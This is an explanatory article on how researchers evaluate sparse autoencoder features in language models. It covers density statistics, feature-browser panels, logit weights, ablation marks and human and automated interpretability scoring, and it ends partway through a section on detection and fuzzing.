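# Evaluating sparse autoencoder features: global statistics and evidence from individual inputs

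## Sparse autoencoder features and three kinds of evidence about them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into pieces a person might understand, called features. One sparse autoencoder can learn thousands or millions of features, and training doesn't name them. People therefore learn about a feature mostly from summaries, such as how often it fires, the snippets of text on which it fires most strongly, and a label of a few words. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about how much one can conclude from these summaries.

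### Tokens, activations and mixed-up neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called the token's activation vector at that layer. Later layers compute on these vectors, and the model finally produces a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a deliberately tiny language model whose activation vectors had 512 entries, each the output of one neuron.

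Examining neurons one at a time and writing down what makes each of them fire mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in that tiny model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are of little use for explanation because their firing doesn't show which of those things caused it.

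The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. So a network could give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and store far more concepts than it has neurons. The drawback is that when one concept is present, several others look slightly present too. If concepts are sparse, meaning that any one text involves only a few of them, this interference is rare and the extra capacity outweighs it. One of the toy networks had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present together, the network learned to represent only the two most important. When each was absent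 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Mixed (polysemantic) neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires on just one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. Lecomte and colleagues attribute mixed neurons to regularization and noise during training, according to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024). Sparse autoencoders rely on the superposition account. If concepts have their own directions, it should be possible to find them.

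### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector

Let $x$ be the activation vector of one token, a list of $n$ numbers. The sparse autoencoder has $m$ features, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes how active each feature is:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those activations alone:

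$$\hat{x} = b_d + W_d f = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $f$ is a list of $m$ numbers, and its entry $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token. $W_e$ is an $m \times n$ table of learned weights, $b_e$ is a list of $m$ learned offsets, and $b_d$ is a list of $n$ learned offsets that serves as a baseline. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature's activation can be exactly zero. $W_d$ is an $n \times m$ table of learned weights whose $i$-th column, $d_i$, is the direction of feature $i$ in the model's activation space. Each $d_i$ has length 1. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ approximates the model's activation vector as the baseline plus a weighted sum of the directions $d_i$. The weights in this sum are the feature activations $f_i$, most of which are zero.

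Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1\Big)$$

$X$ is the set of activation vectors used for training, and $|X|$ is their number (about 8 billion). $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$ is the squared reconstruction error, $\|f\|_1$ is the sum of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high $\lambda$ switches more features off and loses information, while a low one gives faithful reconstructions that are harder to interpret. The directions have fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to match. The penalty also tends to shrink activations below their proper size, and some later designs drop it.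 The TopK variant, for example, keeps only the K largest activations on each token.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it learns. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for their 512 neurons. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 of those features were active on an average token. One of the features they found responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

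The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and low total activation. It has no term for whether features are understandable or for what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues warned that a feature could therefore reflect a pattern in the training text that plays no part in the model's own computation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) likewise argues that finding a sparse and plausible-looking decomposition does not show that the model uses it. However, because the autoencoder is not trained on the model's outputs, a feature's effect on those outputs can serve as an independent check on its apparent meaning.

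Each feature has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder column, which determines what it contributes when it does. The two don't have to match. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work in *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction.

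### Scores, summaries, single inputs and interventions

A dictionary-level score is one number for a whole dictionary. Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and found that this reduced the model's performance 21% as much as deleting the layer's output would, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. Another common score is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both kinds of score and notes that explained variance doesn't measure how reconstruction errors affect the model's performance. Dictionary-level scores measure how much of a layer the dictionary captures, but they give no information about any particular feature.

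*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) examines a feature that fired mostly on apostrophes in a large sample of text. Apostrophes were especially dominant at high activations, while some other punctuation appeared at lower ones. This is a feature-level summary, which describes one feature across many inputs. Other feature-level summaries include the top-activating examples, the label, the other panels of a feature browser, and activation density, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. These summaries describe what sort of text usually makes the feature fire.

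Per-example evidence concerns one input. It shows whether the feature fired on a particular apostrophe, how strongly, what else was active there, and whether the feature mattered for the output. This can differ from what the summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feature does not fire on all apostrophes, so a reader who knew only the label "apostrophes" would sometimes wrongly expect it to fire. They also show two other features that respond to apostrophes in different settings, one in words like "we'll" and one in words like "don't".

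Apart from the last question, about the output, all the evidence so far comes from observation. In an intervention, the researcher changes the model's computation. The simplest form is ablation, in which the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution $f_i d_i$ from the activation vector, lets the model finish its computation and compares the outputs to see what the model would have done without the feature. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated the apostrophe feature, the main result was a lower score for "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". An intervention on a single input also provides per-example evidence. A researcher can also repeat the intervention over thousands of inputs and average the results, but this average is another summary, with the usual weaknesses of averages.

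### Specificity and sensitivity

Two numbers measure how well a feature matches its proposed concept. Specificity, usually called precision in machine learning, is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity, usually called recall, is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. In medical testing, "specificity" has a different meaning: how often a test is negative when the disease is absent.

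An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose a researcher measures a feature's activation on 1,000,000 tokens and can reliably tell where the concept occurs.

| Invented counts | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Feature does not fire | 1,300 | 997,700 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The density is 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The specificity is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The sensitivity is 700 out of 2,000, or 35%. The feature is informative, since the concept appears on 0.2% of all tokens but on 70% of the tokens where the feature fires, a 350-fold increase. However, 30% of its firings are on tokens without the concept, and it misses about two thirds of the tokens with the concept.

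If the researcher looks at the top 20 examples, all 20 may show the concept. These are the strongest 2% of the firings, and the 300 off-concept firings could easily all be among the other 980. If strength had nothing to do with the concept, the chance of 20 hits in a row would be about 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand. A clean top 20 is therefore good evidence that strong firings go with the concept, but the hit rate among the remaining 980 is only 69% in this example.

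The 1,300 misses are harder to notice. No list of activating examples can reveal them, however long it is, because it includes only texts on which the feature fired. Finding misses requires texts chosen in some other way. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature fired on them. They looked at 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model given only the label could predict very well where the feature fires. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had poor sensitivity, firing on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. The method had already excluded nearly four in five of the features sampled, including the rare ones, so the percentage for a whole dictionary could be quite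 different.

It can be hard in practice to know reliably where a concept occurs. Bricken and colleagues chose some concepts that a simple program can detect, such as Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature fires. No such program exists for abstract concepts, so Templeton and colleagues asked another language model to rate how well the text matched the concept on a scale from 0 to 3. A poor result can also mean that the proposed concept is wrong and the feature is fine. For example, the feature from Cunningham and colleagues has low sensitivity as a detector of all apostrophes, but may not as a detector of apostrophes that come before an "s".

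### Why the evidence is in dispute

Researchers need summaries because there are too many features to inspect individually. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders for two of the company's open models, contains over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Looking at each feature for one minute would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 250 working years. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes the collection's successor, which covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

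But people often want to know about a single case. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request while a feature labeled "harmful requests" is active. The model may have mistaken the request for a harmful one, but the active feature isn't enough to show that. Even if the label describes the feature well in general, this firing may be one of the three in ten that are about something else. Or the firing may match the label but have nothing to do with the refusal. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, notes that features with clear descriptions of what activates them can have weak or unexpected effects on the output. Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features but conceded that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether those features faithfully capture the model's computations.

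Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three easily confused claims in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help someone steer the model's output towards a sentiment, or be part of how the model itself determines sentiment. Each claim needs its own test. Researchers still disagree about which evidence deserves the most weight, and most of them, including Bricken and colleagues, use more than one kind.

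One view is that good summaries are the best evidence, because a feature's meaning depends on how it behaves across many inputs, and a few hand-picked cases can be made to show almost anything. A second view is that researchers have to examine a feature on the input in question, alongside whatever else is active there, because pooling inputs hides the differences that matter for explaining a particular output. A third view is that both kinds of evidence support only a guess until someone intervenes on the feature, since a feature can track a concept perfectly without affecting what the model does.

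## What feature browsers and global statistics report

Researchers usually start evaluating a feature in a feature browser, a website with one page for each feature. Each page consists of panels, most of which show summaries computed in advance from a fixed collection of text. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic released a browser that covers every feature in 90 dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts dictionaries for many different language models, now lets users search about 50 million features and similar directions. The two look alike because *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), a program that produces data for Neuronpedia, began as a replication of Anthropic's interface.

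Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, *SAE Features*, describes a feature as a "thing that the model knows", but no single panel provides enough evidence for that claim.

### The text behind the panels

Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the Pile for their browser. The Pile is a large public collection of text on which they had also trained the language model. They took only 10 tokens from each passage, so the sample covers about 10 million passages. The browser displays each token with four more on either side.

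Other pages rest on other text. Neuronpedia's page for a feature of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens. For a feature of Pythia-70M, a small research model, Neuronpedia uses 32,768 passages of the same length. For a feature of a newer Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, Neuronpedia uses 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from collections of chat conversations. The same density therefore stands for very different amounts of evidence:

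| Model | Text | Tokens | Firings at a density of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model | the Pile | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | the Pile | 3,145,728 | 31 |
| Pythia-70M | the Pile | 4,194,304 | 42 |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | chat conversations | 121,930,240 | 1,219 |

The choice of text can also obscure features. This Gemma 2 9B is the instruction-tuned version, but its page uses text from the Pile. A feature that fires mainly in conversations would look rarer there than it is when people use the model. A feature that depends on something 500 tokens back can't be seen in a 128-token passage.

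### Activation density

Density counts every token on which the feature's activation is above zero, however weak. It carries no information about meaning, but it can rule meanings out. Suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens and its proposed concept occurs on a share $q$. Even with the largest possible overlap,

$$\text{sensitivity} \le \frac{p}{q}, \qquad \text{specificity} \le \frac{q}{p}.$$

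In the invented counts used earlier, $p$ was 0.1% and $q$ was 0.2%, so the feature could have fired on at most half of the concept's occurrences, whatever its top examples looked like.

Neuronpedia rounds densities to a thousandth of a percent, so a feature shown at 0.000% may still have fired. The page for the 27-billion-parameter model shows this figure. If it comes from the same 122 million tokens as the rest of the page, the feature could have fired about 600 times.

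Density mattered most to Bricken and colleagues during training, because they had no single measure of a dictionary's quality. They had tried scoring dictionaries by total information content, but the score generally didn't track how interpretable the features seemed. So they used a combination of reading features by hand, reconstruction error, toy models with known answers, and a histogram of densities.

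The histogram plots the distribution of densities for every feature in a dictionary on a logarithmic scale. The researchers used it to check how many features the dictionary had recovered and how rare the rarest of these were. It takes seconds to read, and it let them compare training settings without studying any individual feature.

Many of the histograms had two peaks. In one dictionary, the features in one peak fired on about one token in 10 million, and those in the other on about one in 100,000. The researchers could make sense of almost all the features around the more frequent peak and almost none around the rarer one, though they call this evidence anecdotal. In large dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty the peaks overlapped, but the researchers could still separate the two groups by also using each feature's encoder offset and the match between its encoder row and its decoder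 column. Larger dictionaries also kept revealing rarer features, which suggested to them that they hadn't found all the features even in this tiny model.

The histogram is a reasonable guide for choosing a training setup. But if researchers choose a setup because its histogram looks healthy, that histogram is not further evidence that the final dictionary's features are good.

### Dead and ultra-rare features

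The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, called A/1, has 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning that they fired on none of the 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers left both groups, 11% of the dictionary, out of their later analysis, so their later statements about the typical A/1 feature, such as how interpretable it is, describe only the other 3,636.

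If we treat tokens as independent, a "dead" feature that never fires in 100 million tokens has a true density below about three in 100 million on text like the Pile, with 95% confidence. It might still fire on other kinds of text.

Dead features waste capacity, so the researchers tried to revive them. At four points in the first tenth of training, they looked for features that hadn't fired over the previous 12,500 steps, or roughly 100 million activation vectors. They pointed each one at an input the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, then let training continue. This gave them more features that were likely to be interpretable.

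The ultra-rare group is harder to explain. Bricken and colleagues think it is an artifact of training the autoencoder, with no counterpart in the language model. In their runs, more of these features died with longer training, which fits the idea that they are gradually dying.

In his replication, Nanda found no dead features, but more than half of the features in his dictionary were ultra-rare. Almost all of these ultra-rare features had nearly the same encoder weights, so they were detecting the same thing, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. Their decoder weights differed. The same encoder direction appeared when he trained again from a different random starting point. He took this as a sign that the direction reflects something true about the language model, but he couldn't work out what it represents. When he forced a new autoencoder to avoid that direction, it formed another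 ultra-rare cluster around a different one.

Neither account is fully convincing. Nanda's result shows that the features aren't plain noise, but it doesn't rule out the explanation that Bricken and colleagues prefer, because a training artifact that depends on the language model's activations could also reappear with every new random start. The two proportions aren't directly comparable, because Nanda's cut-off for "ultra-rare" was one token in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the one for A/1. Ordinary features in A/1 typically have densities between one in a thousand and one in a million, so many of them would count as ultra-rare under Nanda's cut-off.

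### Near-dead and very dense features

The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many features count as dead. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) gives the clearest example, in the ordinary TopK autoencoder it compares with a variant that adds random noise to the features. The TopK autoencoder had 2,048 features and kept the 256 largest activations on each token. Over a million tokens, it selected 99.3% of its features at least once, so almost none were dead by that measure, but 75.4% fell below the paper's "near-dead" cut-off.

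If the autoencoder used all its features equally, it would select each on 256 out of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%. Baker and Li set the threshold for "near-dead" at a tenth of that rate, 1.25% of tokens. A feature just below this threshold is still about 12,500 times as frequent as the A/1 cut-off, so "near-dead" in one paper can describe a feature that would be unusually active in another. Baker and Li also used a second threshold at half the uniform rate, and they counted a difference between two autoencoders only if it had the same direction at both thresholds. One autoencoder, trained with an extra penalty on large activations, had almost no features below the first threshold but 18.4% below the second.

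Because 256 features are selected for every token, if three quarters of the features are each active on less than 1.25% of tokens, the remaining quarter must average at least 47%. The dictionary looks three-quarters idle, but it also has hundreds of features that are active on about half of all text.

Researchers disagree about whether such dense features are defects. Some argue that a sparse autoencoder should learn specific things, and few specific things are present in half of all tokens. Others argue that some information, such as a token's position in the text, may be relevant almost everywhere, and a feature carrying it would have to be dense. Baker and Li's results weigh slightly against treating uneven use as a fault. The autoencoder with the extra penalty spread its use much more evenly, but it explained 84.6% of the activations' variance, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary one.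 Across nine configurations, those that reconstructed better tended to have more near-dead features. This isn't strong evidence, since the penalty could harm reconstruction in other ways and all the runs used one layer of one small model. Density alone can't show whether a particular feature is a defect, because a useful feature can be just as dense.

### The activation histogram and the example lists

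A feature's own page has a different histogram, which shows the distribution of the feature's nonzero activations. It shows whether most activations are weak and whether they form one group or several, but not which texts belong to which part. For a few hand-picked features, Bricken and colleagues coloured the bars to show whether the concept was present. Text in Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was barely active, and 98% of those with an activation above 5.

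The top-activating examples appear below the histogram. They show the feature's strongest firings, which can be misleading because weaker firings may look different. The share of firings they cover depends on the feature's density. A feature with a density of 0.1% fires 100,000 times in Anthropic's corpus, so 20 top examples cover 0.02% of its firings. Neuronpedia's Gemma 2 9B page lists a density of 0.003%. If that figure comes from the page's own corpus, it amounts to about 94 firings, and 20 examples would cover about a fifth of them.

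To show weaker firings, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into equal intervals (11 for their human ratings) and sampled examples from each. Readers can scroll through these samples to see where the pattern starts to break. But intervals of equal width can hold very different numbers of firings. The interval just above zero might contain most of a feature's firings and another only a handful, and the page would give both about the same space. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* criticizes the browser that Anthropic released in 2024 for this, and suggests printing the share next to each sample, for example "0.4% of activations". Without those shares, readers cannot work out from the samples how often the feature matches its label. The maximum also depends on the corpus, and one unusually strong firing would widen every interval.

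The expected-value plot deals with the same imbalance by weighting each firing by its activation, so each bar's height shows the share of the feature's total activation that comes from that level. Suppose a feature fires 900 times with activation 1 and 100 times with activation 9. The ordinary histogram puts 90% of the firings at the weak level. In the expected-value plot, the two bars are equal because each level has a total activation of 900. If the concept is present in 30% of the weak firings and all of the strong ones, it is present in 37% of all firings, and those firings make up 65% of the total activation.

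Bricken and colleagues used this plot to argue that the weak, off-concept firings of their Arabic feature matter little, since most of its total activation comes from Arabic text. The argument assumes that a firing twice as strong has about twice the effect, which is nearly true in a one-layer model. For larger models, they give only heuristic reasons for this assumption and say that there is no watertight argument. The plot also doesn't help answer questions about a particular weak firing.

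### Logit weights

The panels so far concern what makes a feature fire. Logit weights estimate what it does next. For the one-layer model, the calculation is

$$v_i = d_i^{\top}\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction over the 512 neurons. $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the neurons to the 128 numbers that the layer passes on. The model rescales those numbers nonlinearly before the final step, so the formula approximates the rescaling by subtracting the mean ($\pi$) and multiplying each number by a fixed factor ($L$). $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the result into one weight for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the researchers shift the weights so that their median is zero.

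A feature with activation $f_i$ changes the logit of token $k$ by roughly $f_i v_{ik}$. For example, if the activation is 4 and the weight $v_{ik}$ is 0.5, the feature adds 2 to the logit, which multiplies the token's odds relative to a typical token by about 7.

Browsers list the tokens with the highest and lowest weights. On Neuronpedia's Gemma 2 9B page, the top entries are variants of the word "dashboard", with weights up to 2.17, while the lowest weight is only −0.36. The page's label is also "dashboard", so the feature seems to fire on the word and to promote it. A second Neuronpedia page has the label "percentage values and their significance in a medical or analytical context". Its highest entry is "Podesta", at 0.07, and its lowest weights are −0.06. The page prints ten tokens at each end however small their weights are, and any theme a reader found in these would probably be noise.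 Comparing the two ends of the list is a quick way to check whether there is anything to interpret.

Large weights can overstate a feature's role. Bricken and colleagues give three possible reasons: the feature's activations may be too small for the weights to matter, the feature may fire only where the rest of the model already makes the tokens with large weights very unlikely, or the approximation of the rescaling step may be poor. They didn't find these problems in the features they checked.

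Most of the list can also be irrelevant, even when the top is right. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their language model from another random start and found a pair of features, one in each copy, whose activations had a correlation of 0.98. Both fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both promoted the full stop that follows it. Yet their logit weights were negatively correlated over the whole vocabulary, because the full stop was the only token with a high weight in both and the other weights were interference. In a deep model, a feature at layer 9, like the dashboard feature, also acts through all the later layers, and multiplying its direction by the output weights leaves out those effects.

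### Ablation marks

Anthropic's 2023 browser checks the estimate on actual text. For each example, Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature throughout the passage and compared the probability the model assigned to each token with and without it. An orange background marks the tokens where the feature fired. A blue underline marks a token that became less likely without the feature, which means the feature helped predict it, and a red underline marks one that became more likely. If the feature fires on one token and helps predict the next, the orange background and blue underline appear on adjacent tokens.

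The marks showed that the Arabic feature helped to predict Arabic script at about half strength, and more so at full strength. The only tokens it made less likely were punctuation that other scripts also use.

This is the only panel on the page that reports an intervention, so it supports a stronger conclusion than the others. It shows that removing the feature changed the prediction of a particular word in a particular passage. But the marks cover only the token that actually came next, and the feature may also have affected the probabilities of other tokens. The marks also come from removing one feature at a time, so if two features have the same effect, removing either may produce no mark even though the model relies on the pair. Neuronpedia's guide doesn't describe ablation marks, but visitors can enter any text and see where the feature fires. This helps test a label but doesn't show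 whether the firing affects the model's output.

### Labels, similar features and maps

Many pages include a label written by a language model. For A/1, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 up to 49 examples of a feature: ten from the top interval, two from each of the other 12, five at random, and ten in which the tokens that activate the feature most strongly appeared in other contexts. The last group is meant to help distinguish, for example, a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning from a feature for "the" in general. They also gave Claude the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights.

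One of Neuronpedia's labelling methods uses less context, giving the labelling model 24 tokens around each strongest activation, the strongest token itself and the top ten logits. Because both methods include logit weights, a label that agrees with the logit panel doesn't independently confirm it. Labelling can also fail. One recent entry has the labelling model's reasoning in place of a label, and the reasoning stops before it reaches one.

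The dashboard feature has two labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini wrote "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "dashboard". The labels imply different predictions about whether the feature activates on a sentence about a car's dashboard. Nothing in either label shows which prediction is right, so a label on its own is only a hypothesis to test.

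Another Neuronpedia panel lists the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to that of the current feature. Bricken and colleagues showed similar information on a map. They took each feature's direction, a list of 512 numbers, and used a method called UMAP to place the features on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. They put dictionaries of different sizes on one map, and features for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, formed a tight cluster. The smallest dictionary had one such feature, A/1 had three, and the next larger dictionary had many more.

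Neighbouring features on the map make similar contributions to the layer but may fire on different text. Of the three base64 features in A/1, one fires mainly on letters, one on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. Their decoder directions are similar, but their encoder weights point further apart, which helps keep them from firing on each other's inputs. A reader can use the neighbours to find related features to check. The map doesn't show how often a feature fires or whether it matters. Distances between far-apart clusters mean little because flattening 512 dimensions onto a plane distorts them.

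### The view organised by text

Alongside the feature pages, Bricken and colleagues published a second view, organized by text rather than by feature. It covers 25 texts and lists every feature that is active on each token.

A feature's own page and a list of all features active on a text can give different impressions of the same facts. In a random sample of Arabic text, the main Arabic feature failed to fire on five occurrences of "al-", the equivalent of "the". The feature's page covers only that feature, so it shows these only as misses. The list shows another Arabic feature firing in exactly those five places, so the dictionary did detect the script, but with a different feature.

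The text view shows which features occur together on a passage, but not whether a feature usually behaves that way, and 25 texts are too few to find out. Neuronpedia lets visitors run any text of their own through a model and search for the features that activate most strongly. Each result links to a feature page, where visitors interpret the feature from its label and top examples, so reading a single text usually still depends on these summaries.

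## The case for summaries: most features look interpretable

Hand-picked examples show that a sparse autoencoder can find interpretable features, but not how often it does. If 99% of the features in a million-feature dictionary were meaningless, the remaining 10,000 could still provide many convincing examples. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that they had cherry-picked the features they studied in most detail, including the Arabic one, because these were easier to analyze.

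Researchers who favour summaries deal with this by drawing features at random and judging them all by the same rules, so nobody can pick the flattering cases. They can also apply those rules to individual neurons or to another dictionary and compare the results. Sampling works at any scale, because an estimate's precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dictionary size. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen features make sense, the true share is probably between 71% and 87%, whether the dictionary has four thousand features or 34 million.

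### One annotator's ratings

Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgment, so they started with human ratings. Adam Jermyn, a coauthor, rated a random set of features and neurons blind, which presumably means he didn't know which were which.

The researchers wanted to avoid a weakness of their own earlier work, which had relied mostly on top-activating examples. Jermyn therefore saw examples from the whole range of activations, along with the tokens that the feature or neuron promotes most. He formed one interpretation from all of this and then scored separate activation intervals against it:

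| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their weights are clearly separate from the rest | 0–1 |
| How narrow the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the one-point item applies only when the promoted tokens fit imperfectly. The researchers considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, a threshold they called very subjective.

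Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Confidence, fit to the activating tokens and narrowness add up to at most 11 points, so for at least half of the feature intervals, the interpretation also fitted the feature's estimated effect on the output to some degree.

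This is a small study, covering only about two and a half intervals per feature or neuron, and it had a single rater, so we can't tell how far another person would have agreed. Blinding may not have helped much, because someone who has looked at many neurons could probably recognize one by its mix of unrelated contexts. Still, a bias of two or three points wouldn't close a gap of 12. The comparison with neurons therefore seems fairly reliable, but the absolute scores depend on one person's idea of what counts as a good fit. Nanda's replication gives some independent support, since he found that a "significant fraction" of the features were interpretable, though he gave no number in his comment on the paper.

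Bricken (2025) includes the 2023 study in a doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*. One of its caveats is that the ratings overstate how interpretable a typical firing is, because most of a feature's firings are weak and the weak intervals were less interpretable. Bricken responds with the argument made for the Arabic feature, that strong firings account for most of the effect.

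A random sample also counts every feature equally, however much it matters to the model, and the most important features could be systematically harder to interpret than the rest. Bricken thinks they are probably easier, based on looking through the most active ones. That may well be right, but random sampling was meant to replace impressions formed by browsing.

### Simulation: predicting activations from a label

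To rate more features than a person could, Bricken and colleagues used a language model. They adapted a method that Bills and colleagues had developed at OpenAI, now usually called simulation. It tests a label by checking whether someone who knows only the label can predict where the feature fires:

1. Claude 2 writes a label from up to 49 examples of the feature.
2. In a new conversation, Claude receives the label and 60 different examples of nine tokens each, without their activations. Six come from the feature's top activation interval, 24 from the other intervals and ten from random text. The remaining 20 contain the feature's strongest tokens in other contexts.
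3. Claude predicts an activation from 0 to 9 for each of the 540 tokens.
4. The researchers calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This compares the order of the two sets of numbers. It is 1 if they rank the tokens identically and around 0 if they are unrelated. If Claude predicts the same number everywhere, there is no correlation to calculate, and the feature scores 0.

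A hypothetical feature fires on "the" in writing about machine learning. In "we train the network on the new data set", with each word as one token, its activation is 8 on the first "the", 6 on the second and 0 elsewhere. It doesn't fire in "she opened the door and saw the old dog".

With the label "'the' in writing about machine learning", a language model might predict 7 for each "the" in the first snippet and 0 for everything else. The correlation over the 18 tokens is 0.998. With the label "the word 'the'", the model would predict 7 for all four occurrences, and the correlation would fall to 0.66. The two labels would produce the same predictions on the first snippet alone, which is why a third of the test examples show the feature's strongest tokens in other contexts.

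Claude predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. The researchers also tested whether the labels could predict which output tokens a feature promotes. They gave Claude a label and 100 tokens, and asked whether each token would plausibly come next when the feature fired. Half the tokens were random, and half had high logit weights but were not among the top ten, which Claude had seen when writing the label. On average, Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

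This second result matters because, if features merely reflected patterns in text, we would have no obvious reason to expect their labels to predict the tokens they promote. But the top ten tokens may already have shaped the label, and the next 50 are likely to be similar to those ten. An accuracy of 74% is also only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

The mix of the 60 examples also affects the activation scores. Half of them come from places where the feature fires, although a typical feature in this dictionary fires on fewer than one token in a thousand. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each example by how common it is in ordinary text. Almost all the weight then went to random examples on which the features rarely fire. Many features' scores dropped close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

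The researchers argue that the weighted score is a poor measure because it favours labels that describe what a feature does not fire on and penalises even a small rate of false alarms. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to test whether somebody has understood the feature, but less reassuring if the aim is to predict firings in ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 1,000, and a reader using its label correctly predicts that firing but also predicts firings on 1% of all other tokens. About 10 out of every 11 predicted firings would be wrong, even though the label captures the concept.

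For 13% of features and 19% of neurons, Claude failed to mark where its label began and ended, so the scoring step received Claude's whole chain of reasoning, which could contain extra hints. The researchers found no significant difference between these scores and the others.

Other researchers have since used simulation scores to compare sparse autoencoders with rival methods. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied OpenAI's protocol to two layers of Pythia-70M, and in both, sparse coding features scored higher than every alternative tested. But a high average still needs a control, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns that it doesn't guarantee that the model learned the features. Scoring data can also contain shortcuts that let a poor label score well.

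### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the features in their 34-million-feature dictionary were dead over a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million live features. Scoring all of these at 540 predictions each would take over six billion predictions.

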